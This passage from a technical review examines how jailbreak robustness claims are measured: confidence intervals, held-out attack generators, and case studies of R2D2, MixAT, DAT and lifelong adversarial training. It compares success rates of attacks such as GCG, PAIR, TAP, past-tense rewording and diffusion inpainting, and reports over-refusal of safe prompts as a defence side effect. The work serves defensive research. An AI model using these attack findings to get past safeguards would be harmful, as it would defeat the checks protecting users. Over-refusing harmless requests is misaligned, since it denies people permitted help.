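where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With 100 requests and an ASR of 10%, the interval runs from about 5.5% to 17.4%. With no successes at all, it runs from 0% to 3.7%. The more familiar normal approximation would give an interval of zero width in that case, as if the developer had proved that the attack never works. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends against that approximation for tests with fewer than a few hundred items.

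In the opening example, each figure comes from 100 requests. If the two results are treated as independent, the fall from 42% to 35% on the held-out generator is compatible with anything from a 6-point rise to a 20-point fall. The transfer ratio, estimated at 0.19, could therefore easily be zero. Testing both models on the same seed requests and analysing the results in pairs usually narrows this range.

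Writing many rewordings of each request adds less information than the total suggests, because a model that refuses one version will often refuse the others. *GYROval* (2026), a study of cultural values in language models, gives the standard correction from survey research. If each request has m rewordings and the correlation between their results is ρ, the developer should divide the sample size by

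1 + ρ(m − 1)

With 100 requests, 20 rewordings of each and a correlation of ρ = 0.5 between results for the same request, the 2,000 results contain about as much information as 190 independent ones. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) points out that if the correlation is perfect, each request counts only once.

### Uncertainty from the generators

The same reasoning applies to generators when the claim is about ones the developer has not tested. *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* (2017), an econometrics paper, explains that the right way to calculate standard errors depends on whether the population of interest includes groups outside the sample. More PAIR prompts make the result more precise for a claim about PAIR alone, but for a claim about rewording in general, the unit of sampling is the generator.

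Suppose a trained model's ASR is 10%, 20% and 36% on three held-out generators, with 1,000 different requests for each. Pooling all 3,000 results gives an average of 22%, with a margin of error of only 1.5 points. Treating the three generators as the sample gives a standard 95% interval from below zero to about 55%. More requests per generator would hardly narrow this interval, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from differences between generators.

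A simpler calculation leads to the same conclusion without assuming a particular distribution. If a fourth generator comes from the same population as the first three, it has a one-in-four chance of producing the highest ASR of the four. Reducing that chance to 5% would take 19 held-out generators. *GYROval* cites about 50 groups as the usual minimum for the standard statistical corrections, far more than any published test of this kind is likely to have.

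Even these calculations overstate how certain the results are, because they treat the generators as a random sample. Researchers tend to choose well-known methods with public code, and closely related methods such as PAIR and TAP together provide little more evidence than one generator would. Testing on three held-out generators can show that a model fails to generalise, but it can't establish that the model will resist other generators.

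### Average and worst-case scores

An average over generators can hide a generator that nearly always works. A report should therefore give each generator's result, as well as the average and the worst result. A stricter measure counts a request as a success for the attacker if any of the attacks succeeds on it.

Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, show how much these measures can differ for a single generator. They ran PAIR on Mistral-7B with three sets of instructions and one, two or three rounds of revision. The attack success rate averaged 39.7% over the nine versions and reached 69% for the best one, while 88% of the requests succeeded with at least one version. Part of the rise from 69% to 88% probably comes from having more attempts, but the researchers did not test this by running the best version repeatedly.

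The worst case also depends on which attacks the developer includes. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tested a guard model that blocks harmful exchanges. A genetic search got past the guard in 3% of attempts, while an attack driven by a language model did so in 19%, even though the genetic search tried a median of 720 candidates per request and the other attack tried 24. A developer who tested only the genetic search might have concluded that the guard was almost impossible to get past.

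The "any attack" score can only rise as a developer adds attacks, so a model tested on three generators may look safer than an identical one tested on ten. Worst-case scores, including those that Hu and colleagues report for their distributional training method, are comparable only if the tests use the same attacks and the same number of attempts. For a held-out test, the developer should also calculate the score without the training generator, because successes on familiar rewordings don't measure transfer.

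### The determined attacker

One objection to held-out averages is that they understate the risk from a determined attacker, who can try many generators, revise each prompt after a refusal and stop at the first success. Five generators can average a 20% success rate even if one of them succeeds 80% of the time.

A claim that a model can withstand determined attackers needs adaptive attacks with large budgets and a worst-case score, because low success rates per attempt can add up even without a skilled attacker. When Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 the same 50 unmodified harmful requests 100 times each, it gave at least one harmful answer to 50% of them according to their StrongREJECT-style judge, and to about 42% according to an informal manual check. With a single response per request, its attack success rate had been zero.

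A held-out test measures whether the training taught the model to recognise harmful requests in unfamiliar wording. An adaptive attack can't show this by itself. If the attack succeeds on 95% of requests, the model might recognise harm well but have a rare weakness that the search found, or it might have learned nothing beyond the training generator's style. These two models would behave very differently with people who phrase a harmful request in their own way and give up after one or two refusals. They would also need different fixes, so a developer who wants to improve the training has reason to run both tests.

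### What a report should disclose

Readers can check a claim about robustness to rephrasing only if the report includes

- the parts of each generator, which generators supplied training data, and which ones influenced the choice of model;
- the number and source of the seed requests, and any overlap with the training requests;
- ASR for the baseline, plain-only and trained models on every generator, including generators with poor results;
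- attempts per request, stopping rules, response length and sampling temperature;
- whether the rewordings were adaptive or static, and how the developer selected any stored prompts;
- the judge's version, instructions and threshold, with its error rates against human labels for each model and generator;
- the share of rewordings discarded because they had lost the harmful request;
- refusal rates for harmless requests reworded by each generator;
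- intervals that match the claim, with generators as the unit of sampling if the claim extends to unseen ones.

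## What the HarmBench results show about R2D2

R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense) is a good worked example because its developers trained it against one attack and published its results on many. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it alongside HarmBench in 2024 and reported that it greatly improved robustness "across a wide range of attacks". R2D2 is no longer current. *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (2024) treated it as a baseline, alongside methods that perturb a model's internal representations instead of its prompts. More recent work, such as *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (2026), compares its own results with those of Hu and colleagues' distributional training.

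### How R2D2 trains a model

GCG is too slow to optimise prompts from scratch at every training step, so R2D2 keeps a pool of test cases throughout training and improves them a little at a time as the model changes. Each test case pairs a prompt xᵢ, made of a harmful request and a GCG string, with a target tᵢ, the opening of a compliant answer.

1. Fill the pool with 180 test cases and start from the base version of Mistral 7B.
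2. Draw eight cases at random and run five GCG steps on each, which makes the current model more likely to begin its reply with the target.
3. Update the model once to make it refuse the eight revised prompts.
4. After every 50 updates, reset a random 20% of the pool (36 cases) to keep the strings varied.
5. Stop after 500 updates.

The run took 16 hours on eight data-centre chips, or 128 chip-hours. It revised test cases 4,000 times in total. Optimising 4,000 prompts from scratch, at 20 minutes each, would have taken about 1,300 chip-hours.

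Each update minimises the sum of three losses:

L_total = L_away + L_toward + L_SFT

L_away = −log(1 − f(tᵢ | xᵢ))

L_toward = −log f(t_refusal | xᵢ)

As before, f(t | x) is the model's probability of producing t after x. The away loss counters GCG by making the target less likely. It is 2.3 if GCG has raised the target's probability to 0.9, but only 0.01 if the probability is 0.01, so it matters mainly when the attack is working. The toward loss trains the model to give a fixed refusal, t_refusal. L_SFT is the ordinary fine-tuning loss on UltraChat, a set of harmless conversations, and keeps the model useful.

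Every prompt that R2D2 learned to refuse contained an optimised string. Ordinary conversations hardly ever contain one, so the string was an almost perfect style cue for refusal.

### Results by attack

Mazeika and colleagues compared R2D2 with Zephyr 7B, a chat model built from the same base model. Zephyr's developers had trained it to be helpful but had not trained it to refuse harmful requests. The table gives ASR on HarmBench's 400 text requests, ordered by relative reduction in ASR.

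| Attack | Adapts to the tested model? | Zephyr 7B | R2D2 | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Yes | 69.5% | 5.5% | 92% |
| Zero-shot generation | No | 60.0% | 7.2% | 88% |
| Human templates | No | 66.0% | 13.6% | 79% |
| Plain requests | No | 65.8% | 14.2% | 78% |
| AutoDAN | Yes | 75.0% | 17.0% | 77% |
| Few-shot generation | Yes | 62.0% | 43.5% | 30% |
| PAP | No | 32.9% | 24.3% | 26% |
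| Stored TAP prompts | No | 69.3% | 54.3% | 22% |
| PAIR | Yes | 58.8% | 48.0% | 18% |
| TAP | Yes | 66.5% | 60.8% | 9% |

In zero-shot generation, a language model writes the prompts without feedback. Few-shot generation starts from those prompts and uses some of them as examples for writing more, favouring those that make the tested model more likely to begin its response with the target. The stored TAP prompts were developed against GPT-4.

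The reductions fall into two groups, with none between 30% and 77%. With GCG as the training generator, the transfer ratio is 0.86 for human templates but 0.28 for PAP, 0.20 for PAIR and 0.09 for TAP. If we treat the two models' rates as independent, PAIR's 10.8-point fall has a 95% interval of about 4 to 18 points. TAP's 5.7-point fall is compatible with no improvement.

The HarmBench paper gives R2D2's ASR on GCG as 5.9% in the text and 5.5% in the full results table, a difference too small to matter. The pattern also doesn't depend on requests that developers were free to use for tuning, because all the rates on the 320 text requests that HarmBench reserves for testing are within about two points of those in the table.

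Mazeika and colleagues themselves wrote that R2D2's improvement was less pronounced for methods unlike GCG, naming PAIR, TAP and few-shot generation. They suggested that robustness that generalises may require training on several diverse attacks. The CHASE paper, by Markasserithodi and colleagues, wrongly states that R2D2 "trains on GCG and evaluates on GCG". The original evaluation included PAIR, TAP, AutoDAN and PAP, four of the five attacks later used for CHASE.

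The broader claim, that R2D2 had the third-lowest average ASR of all the models tested, depends heavily on the choice of attacks. HarmBench's average covers 16 kinds of prompt. Seven of them append an optimised string to the request, and R2D2's ASR on these averages 2.7%. Its ASR averages 39.7% on the six in which a language model writes the prompt. A benchmark with fewer string attacks would have ranked R2D2 as less robust.

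### The appended string as a cue for refusal

HarmBench's results also suggest that R2D2 learned a style cue from GCG. The evidence is clearest on the 100 contextual requests, which come with a passage of background text. R2D2 often answered these even in plain form.

| Prompt | Zephyr 7B | R2D2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 86.0% | 48.0% |
| With a string from GBDA | 81.0% | 0.8% |
| With a GCG string optimised on other models | 82.3% | 0.0% |
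| With a string from UAT | 77.0% | 0.0% |

GBDA and UAT also search for strings to append. All three kinds of string were meant to make the model comply, but they cut R2D2's ASR from 48% to almost nothing. They lowered Zephyr's by at most 9 points, so the strings do not simply make a request unreadable. Even GCG run directly against R2D2 succeeded on only 21% of these requests, less than half the rate with no attack. The most likely explanation is that R2D2 had learned to refuse prompts that contain such a string.

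ASR can't confirm this, because it counts both refusals and garbled answers as failed attacks. A direct test would be to append the same GCG strings to harmless requests. Mazeika and colleagues checked R2D2's usefulness with MT-Bench, where it scored 6.0 out of 10, compared with 6.5 for Mistral 7B Instruct, but MT-Bench's ordinary conversation tasks don't contain these strings.

But R2D2 can't have learned only this cue. A model that only detected GCG-style strings would still have answered plain requests and human templates, since neither contains one. R2D2 did far better than Zephyr on both. On HarmBench's 200 standard requests, which have no background text, ASR on plain requests was 83.0% for Zephyr and 1.0% for R2D2. With human templates, it was 83.4% for Zephyr and 5.2% for R2D2. These gains count against the view that R2D2 simply overfitted to GCG.

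R2D2's HarmBench results are less impressive than they look because it was trained from Zephyr, which had no refusal training. Almost any refusal training would have helped on plain requests. We can't tell how much GCG contributed without a comparison model trained on the same requests without the adversarial strings.

### The gap between strings and rewordings

R2D2 answered 1.0% of the standard requests in plain form, but PAIR succeeded on 57.5% of them and TAP on 76.5%. Rewording therefore undid most of what the training had achieved. One possible reason is that R2D2 was trained on GCG attacks, which leave the request unchanged, so it saw the original wording in every training prompt. Human templates also contain that wording word for word, while PAIR, TAP and PAP replace it.

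Zero-shot generation doesn't fit this explanation neatly. A language model writes those prompts too, yet their ASR against R2D2 on the standard requests was only 1.6%. Perhaps the prompts stay close to the direct wording because no step selects the ones that get past a model. Few-shot generation starts with the same prompts and adds that step, and its ASR was 47.0%.

HarmBench shows that R2D2 is more robust to optimised strings than to rephrasing. R2D2 never trained on a rephraser's output, so this isn't evidence that it learned a rephraser's style. HarmBench also doesn't show whether a model trained on PAIR would resist PAP. The result is evidence that refusal training can generalise well to some new prompts and poorly to others, which gives developers a reason to test on rewordings before claiming robustness to them.

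### Problems with the comparison

Zephyr and R2D2 differ in more than adversarial training. Zephyr's developers first fine-tuned it on conversations and then applied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. Mazeika and colleagues built R2D2 on the code for the first stage and left out DPO. Andriushchenko and Flammarion write that R2D2 went through both stages, but the HarmBench paper explicitly says it did not.

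If DPO made Zephyr more willing to answer harmful requests, a version trained without DPO would have had a lower ASR, and R2D2's true gains would be smaller than those in the table. If DPO had the opposite effect, the gains would be larger. Testing a version of Zephyr trained only through the first stage would have shown which effect DPO had.

R2D2's reductions on PAIR, TAP and PAP are smaller when measured against Mistral 7B Instruct, which Mazeika and colleagues used as the baseline for MT-Bench. That model had an ASR of 52.5% on PAIR, 62.5% on TAP and 27.2% on PAP, which makes R2D2's reductions 9%, 3% and 11%. The reductions on GCG and human templates hardly change, at 92% and 77%. This comparison gives only a rough idea of how much the baseline matters, because Mistral 7B Instruct also had different training from R2D2 and so isn't a proper control either. Still, the gap between strings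 and rewordings is present with both baselines.

Adaptation may also explain the gap, since PAIR and TAP are both adaptive. Comparing live TAP with stored TAP prompts helps estimate the effect of adaptation. On Zephyr, the stored prompts worked slightly better than live TAP, at 69.3% against 66.5%. On R2D2 they worked worse, at 54.3% against 60.8%. Live revision therefore helped TAP against R2D2, which probably explains part of the difference between the 9% reduction for live TAP and the 22% reduction for the stored prompts.

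But adaptation can't account for most of the gap. The stored TAP prompts and PAP's rewordings don't adapt to R2D2, yet their success rates fell by only 22% and 26%. GCG does adapt, and its success rate fell by 92%.

A 7B model can resist PAIR, which succeeded on only 9.3% of requests with Llama 2 7B Chat, compared with 48.0% for R2D2. GCG showed the opposite pattern, succeeding on 32.5% of requests with Llama 2 and 5.5% with R2D2. Meta trained Llama 2 on several rounds of attacks by people, so its training may have covered a broader range of wording. However, Llama 2 also refused many of XSTest's safe prompts.

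### Past-tense questions

Andriushchenko and Flammarion reworded requests in the past tense, without an optimised string, template or elaborate framing, and this also worked on R2D2. The table gives the attack success rate with up to twenty attempts per request.

| Judge | Direct requests | Past tense | Future tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 23% | 98% | 94% |
| Llama-3 70B | 21% | 56% | 65% |
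| Rule-based | 34% | 79% | 87% |

With GPT-4 as the judge, R2D2 had the highest past-tense ASR of the eight models in the main comparison. With Llama-3 70B as the judge, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini had higher ASRs than R2D2. Rewording greatly increased R2D2's ASR under both judges, but it reached 98% under GPT-4 and only 56% under Llama-3 70B. If the twenty attempts were independent, these figures would correspond to success rates of about 18% and 4% per attempt.

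The future-tense results suggest that R2D2's weakness extended beyond questions about history. On the other seven models, the future tense was less effective than the past tense according to both language-model judges. On R2D2, it was almost as effective according to GPT-4 and more effective according to Llama-3 70B. This fits the idea that R2D2's refusals depended on the direct wording of a request, so almost any rephrasing could weaken them.

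Andriushchenko and Flammarion showed that the finished R2D2 model was not robust to simple rephrasing. They did not test Zephyr, so we can't tell whether R2D2's training made past-tense questions less effective, more effective or neither, and we can't calculate a relative reduction like those in the HarmBench table.

### Better transfer in small models

R2D2 performed better on three small chat models, with 500 million to 4 billion parameters. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) reports their ASR before and after R2D2 training.

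| Model | GCG | PAIR | PAP | Crescendo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H2O-Danube3 500M | 62.9% → 20.0% | 72.9% → 10.0% | 46.3% → 4.6% | 37.1% → 34.3% |
| StableLM 2 1.6B | 68.6% → 11.4% | 84.3% → 34.3% | 50.3% → 37.7% | 45.7% → 45.7% |
| H2O-Danube3 4B | 74.3% → 35.7% | 87.1% → 18.6% | 53.1% → 14.0% | 47.1% → 45.7% |

PAIR's success rate fell by 86%, 59% and 79%, compared with 18% in HarmBench. For both Danube models, it fell proportionally more than GCG's, so their transfer ratios are above 1. Training on GCG can therefore make a model much more resistant to rephrasing, and HarmBench's result for one model does not hold for the method in general.

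The Crescendo results make it less likely that the small models simply started refusing everything. Crescendo attacks a model over several turns of conversation, and it worked almost as well after the training as before. A model that refused every message would have resisted it. But a model might still refuse most suspicious-looking single prompts, including harmless ones, and answer an innocuous opening question.

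### Losing robustness elsewhere

On HarmBench's full set of requests, R2D2 had a lower ASR than Zephyr for every attack, so its training transferred at least weakly to all of them. Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024), in *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, found a case in which training against one attack seems to have reduced robustness to another kind of prompt. Instead of judging harmfulness, they counted an output as unsafe if it contained the word "purple", which leaves a judge no room for error.

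Kim and colleagues had ChatGPT write 3,552 questions that mention purple, then used DPO to train three models to answer without using the word. The models succeeded on all the English test questions. GCG strings broke this defence almost completely, so the researchers trained the models further with GCG strings appended to half the questions. The models then avoided the word on every test question with a new GCG string from the same batch of searches.

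The researchers also translated the test questions into French and checked whether the models avoided "violet", the French word for purple. Higher figures are better.

| Model | No training | After DPO | After further training on GCG strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned Llama | 17.5% | 98.2% | 68.1% |
| Vicuna | 23.9% | 99.6% | 24.6% |
| Llama 2 Chat | 36.5% | 98.6% | 73.3% |

The first round of training carried over to French almost perfectly, although it used only English questions. The further training undid part of this transfer for two models and nearly all of it for Vicuna. Half of the questions in the further training had no string added to them, but this did not prevent the loss.

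The way Kim and colleagues chose their models exaggerates the effect. After the first round, they compared several training settings and kept the model that did best on French validation questions. After the second, they chose the settings that did best on English questions, with and without GCG strings. The models that entered the second round were therefore unusually good at French, and any further training might have brought them back to a more typical level. One rejected first-round version of Llama 2 Chat avoided the word on all the English validation questions but only 74.9% of the French ones, close to the 73.3% after training on GCG strings.

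Vicuna's fall to 24.6% is too large to explain so easily. The lowest French score among its first-round versions that avoided the word on at least 95% of English questions was 62.6%. To measure the damage from the GCG strings themselves, Kim and colleagues would have needed to train another copy of each model on plain questions for the same number of additional steps and choose its settings in the same way.

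## Claims from training on mixed or generated rephrasings

Several later projects have trained on more diverse attacks, as Mazeika and colleagues suggested, using long lists of persuasion strategies, machine-generated prompts and attackers that keep learning. Their results are generally better than R2D2's but harder to interpret, because a generator used in training can no longer serve as a held-out test.

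### How MixAT combines two kinds of attack

Continuous adversarial training (CAT) slightly perturbs the embeddings of a prompt's tokens to make a harmful answer more likely, then trains the model to refuse anyway. This takes much less compute than searching for new wording, but the perturbed embeddings usually don't match any real text.

The method in *MIXAT*, called MixAT, perturbs reworded requests as well as plain ones. If R(x) is the set of PAP rewordings of a request x, the mixed attack can choose any input in

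N(x) = { x′ + δ : x′ in R(x), ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε }

where δ is the perturbation and ε is its maximum size. Half of the training batches, on average, start from PAP rewordings and the rest from plain requests. The attack takes ten steps to find a harmful perturbation. The model then trains on the result with the same three kinds of loss as R2D2.

The results below are attack success rates for Zephyr 7B on 40 HarmBench requests. The perturbations-only model trained for as long as MixAT, so the two differ only in MixAT's use of PAP rewordings.

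| Test prompts | In MixAT's training? | No defence | Perturbations only | PAP only | MixAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | Yes | 85% | 0% | 17.5% | 0% |
| PAP | Yes | 87.5% | 47.5% | 2.5% | 0% |
| TAP | No | 85% | 30% | 5% | 0% |
| PAIR | No | 97.5% | 25% | 15% | 0% |
| AutoDAN | No | 90% | 0% | 2.5% | 0% |
| GCG | No | 85% | 12.5% | 55% | 12.5% |
| Human templates | No | 100% | 2.5% | 57.5% | 5% |
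| At least one succeeds | | 100% | 75% | 77.5% | 15% |

Adding PAP rewordings to the perturbations eliminated the remaining successes of PAIR and TAP but made no difference to GCG. Training on PAP alone also worked well against PAIR, TAP and AutoDAN, but GCG and human templates still succeeded on more than half of the requests.

The "at least one" score slightly favours MixAT, because PAP is held out for the perturbations-only model but not for MixAT. Without PAP, the perturbations-only score would be between 30% and 75%. MixAT's would stay at 15%, since PAP never succeeded against it. MixAT would still be ahead, but possibly by much less.

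The abstract of *MIXAT* gives "at least one" scores below 20% for MixAT and above 50% for earlier defences. But in the full results, MixAT scored 25% on Llama 3 8B and 52.5% on Mistral 7B, while an earlier defence for Llama 3 scored 40%. A version of MixAT that also trains on GCG scored 15% on Llama 3, but GCG was then no longer a held-out attack.

### Whether training on PAP helps against PAIR

The PAP-only models are the paper's best evidence about rewordings because their training included no perturbations. The transfer ratio here compares the relative reduction on PAIR with the relative reduction on PAP.

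| Base model | PAP, before and after PAP-only training | PAIR, before and after PAP-only training | Transfer ratio | PAIR after MixAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 87.5% → 2.5% | 97.5% → 15% | 0.87 | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5% → 5% | 77.5% → 22.5% | 0.77 | 10% |
| Llama 3 8B | 45% → 2.5% | 67.5% → 22.5% | 0.71 | 2.5% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 57.5% → 10% | 82.5% → 50% | 0.48 | 7.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 77.5% → 10% | 95% → 65% | 0.36 | 25% |
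| Qwen2.5 32B | 60% → 35% | 97.5% → 92.5% | 0.12 | 2.5% |

The same training data gave transfer ratios from 0.12 to 0.87 across base models, so a good result on one is weak evidence of a good result on another. Part of this spread is probably noise, since three runs of PAIR against the same CAT-trained model succeeded on 42.5%, 17.5% and 5% of the 40 requests. PAIR's low success rates against MixAT-trained models are more reliable because they recur across most base models. On Zephyr, PAIR succeeded on at most 2.5% of requests at each of the ten PAP shares tested, from 10% to 100%.

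PAIR and TAP use a different search method from PAP, but probably not very different strategies. In the paper's sample prompts for one hacking request, the PAP, PAIR and TAP versions all present the request as legitimate security work. A model could have learned to refuse that framing. The researchers did not label the strategies in the test prompts, so we can't tell how many were new.

The seed requests are also fairly close to the training data, because MixAT trains on requests that resemble HarmBench's and takes its test requests from HarmBench. To check whether this affected the results, the researchers also used 40 unsafe prompts from XSTest, and MixAT's Zephyr model resisted PAP, TAP and PAIR on all of them. The source of the requests can make a large difference. In the same experiments, PAIR succeeded against R2D2 on 7.5% of the HarmBench requests and 87.5% of the XSTest ones.

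MixAT also increased over-refusal. Compliance with XSTest's safe prompts fell from 98.8% to 74% on Zephyr and from 98% to 40% on Llama 3 8B. Three training runs on Zephyr that differed only in their random seed had compliance rates of 88.4%, 74% and 62.8%. None of these prompts is in PAP's style, so MixAT's effect on compliance with harmless persuasive requests is unknown.

### Generating prompts from harmful answers

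Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT), Hu and colleagues' method, replaces the list of persuasion strategies with a diffusion language model. The technique for writing the prompts comes from *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* by Lüdke, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025). They call it inpainting, after the technique of filling in missing parts of an image.

An ordinary language model estimates how likely an answer y is after a prompt x. A diffusion language model learns the joint probability p(x, y) of prompts and answers, so it can also work backwards:

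p(x | y) = p(x, y) / p(y)

In practice, the diffusion model fills in a blank prompt over several dozen steps while the opening of a compliant answer stays fixed.

DAT keeps the prompts that work best on the target model and adds perturbations like CAT's. Its objective is

L = average over (x, y) of [ max over δ of ( log p(y | x + δ) − log p(refusal | x + δ) ) ] + λ · L_KL

where y is a harmful answer and x is a prompt generated from it. Training reduces the worst case over the perturbations δ. L_KL penalises the model for drifting from its original behaviour on ordinary conversations, and λ sets the weight of that penalty.

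### DAT's results on Llama 3

Hu and colleagues tested DAT on 100 JailbreakBench requests and compared it with four earlier defences: CAT, the version of MixAT that trains on GCG, latent adversarial training (LAT) and circuit breakers. LAT perturbs the model's internal activations, and circuit breakers disrupt the internal representations behind harmful answers. The Best-of-N attack randomly scrambles words, capitals and characters. The column of means was calculated for this report from the published rates.

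| Training of Llama 3 8B | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Repeated plain requests | Mean of these four | Inpainting | Any of the five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added training | 39% | 30% | 99% | 33% | 50.3% | 98% | 100% |
| CAT | 4% | 13% | 0% | 0% | 4.3% | 88% | 88% |
| LAT | 9% | 15% | 0% | 1% | 6.3% | 94% | 94% |
| Circuit breakers | 3% | 9% | 56% | 13% | 20.3% | 92% | 94% |
| MixAT with GCG | 4% | 3% | 2% | 1% | 2.5% | 77% | 77% |
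| Diffusion prompts only | 20% | 13% | 88% | 4% | 31.3% | 23% | 88% |
| DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 2% | 4.5% | 32% | 36% |

DAT's advantage depends on the inpainting column. Inpainting is held out for the four earlier defences, but Hu and colleagues used it to generate DAT's training prompts, with the base version of LLaDA-8B. They do not say which model generated the test prompts, but LLaDA-8B is the only diffusion model in their list of models.

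The paper on the attack supports the same reading. Lüdke and colleagues originally generated their test prompts with LLaDA-8B and found that its instruction-tuned version was poor at working backwards from answers. Three of the five researchers on that paper also worked on DAT. DAT's 32% therefore almost certainly comes from a test that used new requests but the same generator as training.

Most of the supporting experiments have the same limitation. Increasing the number of distinct training prompts per request from 1 to 16 cut the success rate from 54% to 22%. Hu and colleagues present this as evidence that DAT approximates the true distribution of prompts better. But the test prompts again came from inpainting, so the result shows that training on more of a generator's output gives better protection against that generator. It is still unknown whether it also helps with prompts written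 by people.

Past-tense rewording and translation would have been good held-out tests. Hu and colleagues cite both in their introduction as simple changes that defeat existing defences, but include neither in their main evaluation.

### The comparison without inpainting

Without inpainting, DAT's mean on Llama 3 is 4.5%, about the same as CAT's 4.3% and slightly worse than MixAT's 2.5%. The results for the second base model are similar.

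| Training of Qwen2.5 14B | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Repeated plain requests | Mean of these four | Inpainting | Any of the five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added training | 92% | 45% | 98% | 27% | 65.5% | 99% | 100% |
| CAT | 9% | 14% | 11% | 0% | 8.5% | 92% | 93% |
| MixAT with GCG | 5% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 1.8% | 75% | 75% |
| DAT | 5% | 0% | 2% | 1% | 2.0% | 14% | 18% |

The paper does not report a worst-case score without inpainting, but the score must lie between the highest of the other four rates and their sum. On Llama 3, this gives 8% to 18% for DAT, 13% to 17% for CAT and 4% to 10% for MixAT. On Qwen, it gives 5% to 8% for DAT, 14% to 34% for CAT and 5% to 7% for MixAT. DAT therefore beats CAT on Qwen, but the ranges don't show that it beats MixAT on either model. GCG isn't held out for this version of MixAT, but excluding it as well hardly changes the comparison.

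PAIR is the only one of the four attacks that rephrases requests, and DAT is closest in design to CAT, so their results on PAIR are the most relevant comparison. On Llama 3, PAIR succeeded on 13% of requests with CAT and 8% with DAT, a difference that could easily be chance with 100 requests. On Qwen, it succeeded on 14% with CAT and 0% with DAT, which is too large a difference to attribute to chance. However, the Qwen version of DAT used 40 steps to find each perturbation, compared with CAT's 20. It also complied with fewer of XSTest's safe prompts, 46.4% against 54.4%. Generated prompts may have helped, but stronger perturbations and a greater tendency to refuse could explain some of the gain.

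The Llama 3 model trained on diffusion prompts without perturbations shows more clearly what a model learns from the prompts. Attack success rates against it fell by 77% for inpainting, 57% for PAIR and 11% for Best-of-N. The transfer ratio from inpainting to PAIR is 0.74, which suggests that the model learned more than the prompts' style. This estimate is limited because there is no matching model trained on plain requests without perturbations, and because the two attacks had very different numbers of attempts.

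Published tools already allow a stronger test. Lüdke and colleagues also generated prompts with Dream, a different diffusion model, and these succeeded on 70% of requests against the undefended Llama 3. Testing DAT on Dream's prompts would change the rewriting model but keep the inpainting method. Testing it on ReG-QA would also change the kind of model and the instructions.

### How badly the earlier defences fail on inpainting

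The rates of 77% to 94% for earlier defences do come from a held-out generator, but they overstate the contrast with PAIR, because PAIR had 20 attempts per request and inpainting apparently had 1,024. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, MixAT's 3% on PAIR and 77% on inpainting would both correspond to about 0.15% per attempt. For the undefended Llama 3, the figures would be about 1.8% on PAIR and 0.4% on inpainting. By this rough measure, MixAT's training did transfer to inpainting, but less well, reducing success per attempt by about 62%, compared with about 91% for PAIR.

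But the number of attempts can't be the whole explanation. Lüdke and colleagues gave three methods 2,000 attempts per request against the same MixAT model. Best-of-N succeeded on 2% of the requests, plain paraphrases by a Llama 3 model without safety training on 20%, and inpainting on 88%. Inpainting therefore finds weaknesses that ordinary paraphrasing mostly misses. The 88% comes from a StrongREJECT judge, however, and the figure was only 45% under HarmBench's judge, so the size of the failure is very uncertain even though it is real under both judges.

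### An attacker that keeps finding new strategies

The projects above fix their generator before training starts. In *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) instead improved an attacking model and a defending model in turn. They first had GPT-4o extract strategies from ten papers on jailbreaks. The attacker, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, used these strategies to reword harmful requests from a pool of 4,000.

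When a rewording failed, the attacker analysed the failure and proposed a new strategy. The researchers periodically fine-tuned the attacker on its successful rewordings. They then trained the defender, a Llama 3 model with circuit breakers, to refuse those rewordings, and started a second round against the retrained defender.

Their evaluation groups its tests into "seen", "unseen" and "generalization" attacks. The six seen attacks include past-tense rewording, persuasion and CodeAttack, which hides a request in a programming task. After one round, CodeAttack's success rate fell from 68.5% to 0%. The rate for past-tense rewording fell from 2% to 0%, but that attack was not held out because it was one of the ten papers' strategies.

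The "unseen" attacks come from the same attacker, applied to 100 new requests from the same dataset, so this is a same-generator test, although the label could suggest a different generator. A request counts as broken if any of eight rewordings succeeds. The attacker's success rate fell from 73% to 4% after the first round of defence.

The next step is closer to a held-out test, because the attacker trained against the improved defender, but the defender never trained on this attacker's output. The attacker still succeeded on only 9% of requests. Its success rate against a separate LAT-trained model rose slightly, from 57% to 60%, so it had not simply become weaker. The defender had therefore learned to resist the attacker's newer strategies, at least those the attacker could find in one more round.

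The successful strategies also changed. Fiction and role-play fell from about a quarter of them in the first round to less than 5% in the second, when technical language and indirect questions became the most common. The defender had become better at refusing harmful fiction, but Wang and colleagues don't report whether it also refused harmless fiction. They used XSTest as training data to limit over-refusal, so it was no longer an independent check.

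Only the five "generalization" attacks use methods left out of the initial collection of strategies.

| Held-out attack | Original defender | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| UAT | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| AutoPrompt | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Few-shot generation | 3.75% | 1.25% | 1.25% |
| Simple Adaptive Attack | 100% | 96% | 38% |
| Mean | 20.75% | 19.45% | 7.85% |

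Three of the five attacks had already failed against the original defender, so it could not improve on them. Nearly all of the fall in the mean comes from Simple Adaptive Attack, which combines a handwritten template with an optimised string. Its 100% starting rate depends on a rule-based judge; by a language-model judge's ratings, the original defender resisted most of these attacks. The experiment did not test PAIR, TAP or any other adaptive rephraser from outside the project. It is therefore good evidence that a defender can keep up with one evolving attacker, but weak evidence about other sources of rewordings.

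### Generators in the base model's own training

All these projects start from other developers' models, so they can only hold a generator out of the training they add. For example, Hu and colleagues held PAIR out of DAT's added training, but Llama 3 and Qwen may already have been trained on similar rewordings.

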